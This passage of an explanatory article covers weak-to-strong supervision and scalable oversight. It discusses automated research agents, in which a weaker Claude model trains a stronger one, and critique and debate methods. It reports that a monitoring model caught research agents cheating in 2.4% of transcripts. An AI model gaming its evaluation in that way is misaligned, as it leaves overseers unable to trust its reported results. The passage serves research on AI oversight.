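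$$\frac{\text{trained score} - \text{original score}}{\text{perfect score} - \text{original score}}.$$

This measure resembles PGR but uses a perfect score as the ceiling, so it does not require a correctly trained ceiling model. The agents' target was the geometric mean over the benchmarks, which is zero if performance on any one of them does not improve.

For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also improved results on the hidden benchmark. Chen and colleagues then used that benchmark to choose which methods to study further, so they ran a final test on Petri, a tool that simulates difficult conversations and that they had not used to make any choices. The methods helped there too. Cheating was rarer than in April, but a monitoring model still found it in 2.4% of 1,601 research transcripts, and Chen and colleagues excluded those attempts.

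One part of the study is closer to supervision of a stronger model. The weaker Claude Sonnet 5 designed training for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. Anthropic reports that within 60 hours Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 needed only about 2,400 training examples.

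Sonnet 5 succeeded even though it could not judge Opus 4.8's work, because the work was scored on benchmarks. The result is encouraging for problems whose solutions can be scored, but provides little evidence about other problems. A version of the report under another title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), acknowledges that the findings may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. The study also did not test whether the improvements would persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

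Testing weak supervision on problems with hidden answers always involves assuming that it will work as well on problems without known answers. Problems with known answers are ones that someone was able to solve, so human labels are probably most reliable on them. The reward models matched their ceiling in one domain but fell more than five points short in another, so a good result on one kind of problem can be misleading about performance on another.

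Hidden answers are still useful for ruling out methods. A method that copies its evaluator's misconceptions on problems with known answers is unlikely to do better elsewhere. To detect this copying, the test has to include problems that evaluators commonly get wrong, because on problems they usually get right, a student that imitates its evaluator usually gives the same answers as one that answers correctly.

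### Helping the evaluator

Scalable oversight aims to improve the evaluator's judgement instead of relying on the student to correct it. One approach breaks a hard task into parts that people can check. In debate, two models argue for different answers and a person decides between them. In critique, a model points out flaws in an answer, and the person judging the answer or the model that wrote it takes them into account.

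Even modest help could matter a good deal when an error is common but not universal. If a critique reduces the share of wrong labels that evaluators give to statements about falling objects from 60% to 40%, the student in the earlier example goes from getting all those statements wrong to getting them all right. A persuasive but mistaken critique could do the reverse, so this kind of help has to make true answers easier to defend than false ones.

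In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model critiques a stronger model's answer, and the stronger model then revises it. The weak model only has to suggest a useful direction, not solve the problem or decide whether the answer is right. Similarly, an editor can find the unclear step in a proof without being able to write the proof.

These critiques improved strong models' answers on reasoning and alignment tests without any training. The researchers also selected the better critiques and trained the strong model to answer as it would after reading them. This method, which is close to context distillation with a critique as the context, improved scores on instruction following and difficult science questions. The gains depended on the quality of the critiques, so the method still needs a way to tell good critiques from bad ones.

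Critiques helped less in the April experiment. Wen and colleagues tuned four methods by hand, one of which trained the strong student to write critiques for the weak teacher. None of the four scored above 0.23 on chat preferences. A teacher with half a billion parameters may be unable to use a good critique, which would be less of a problem for a human expert.
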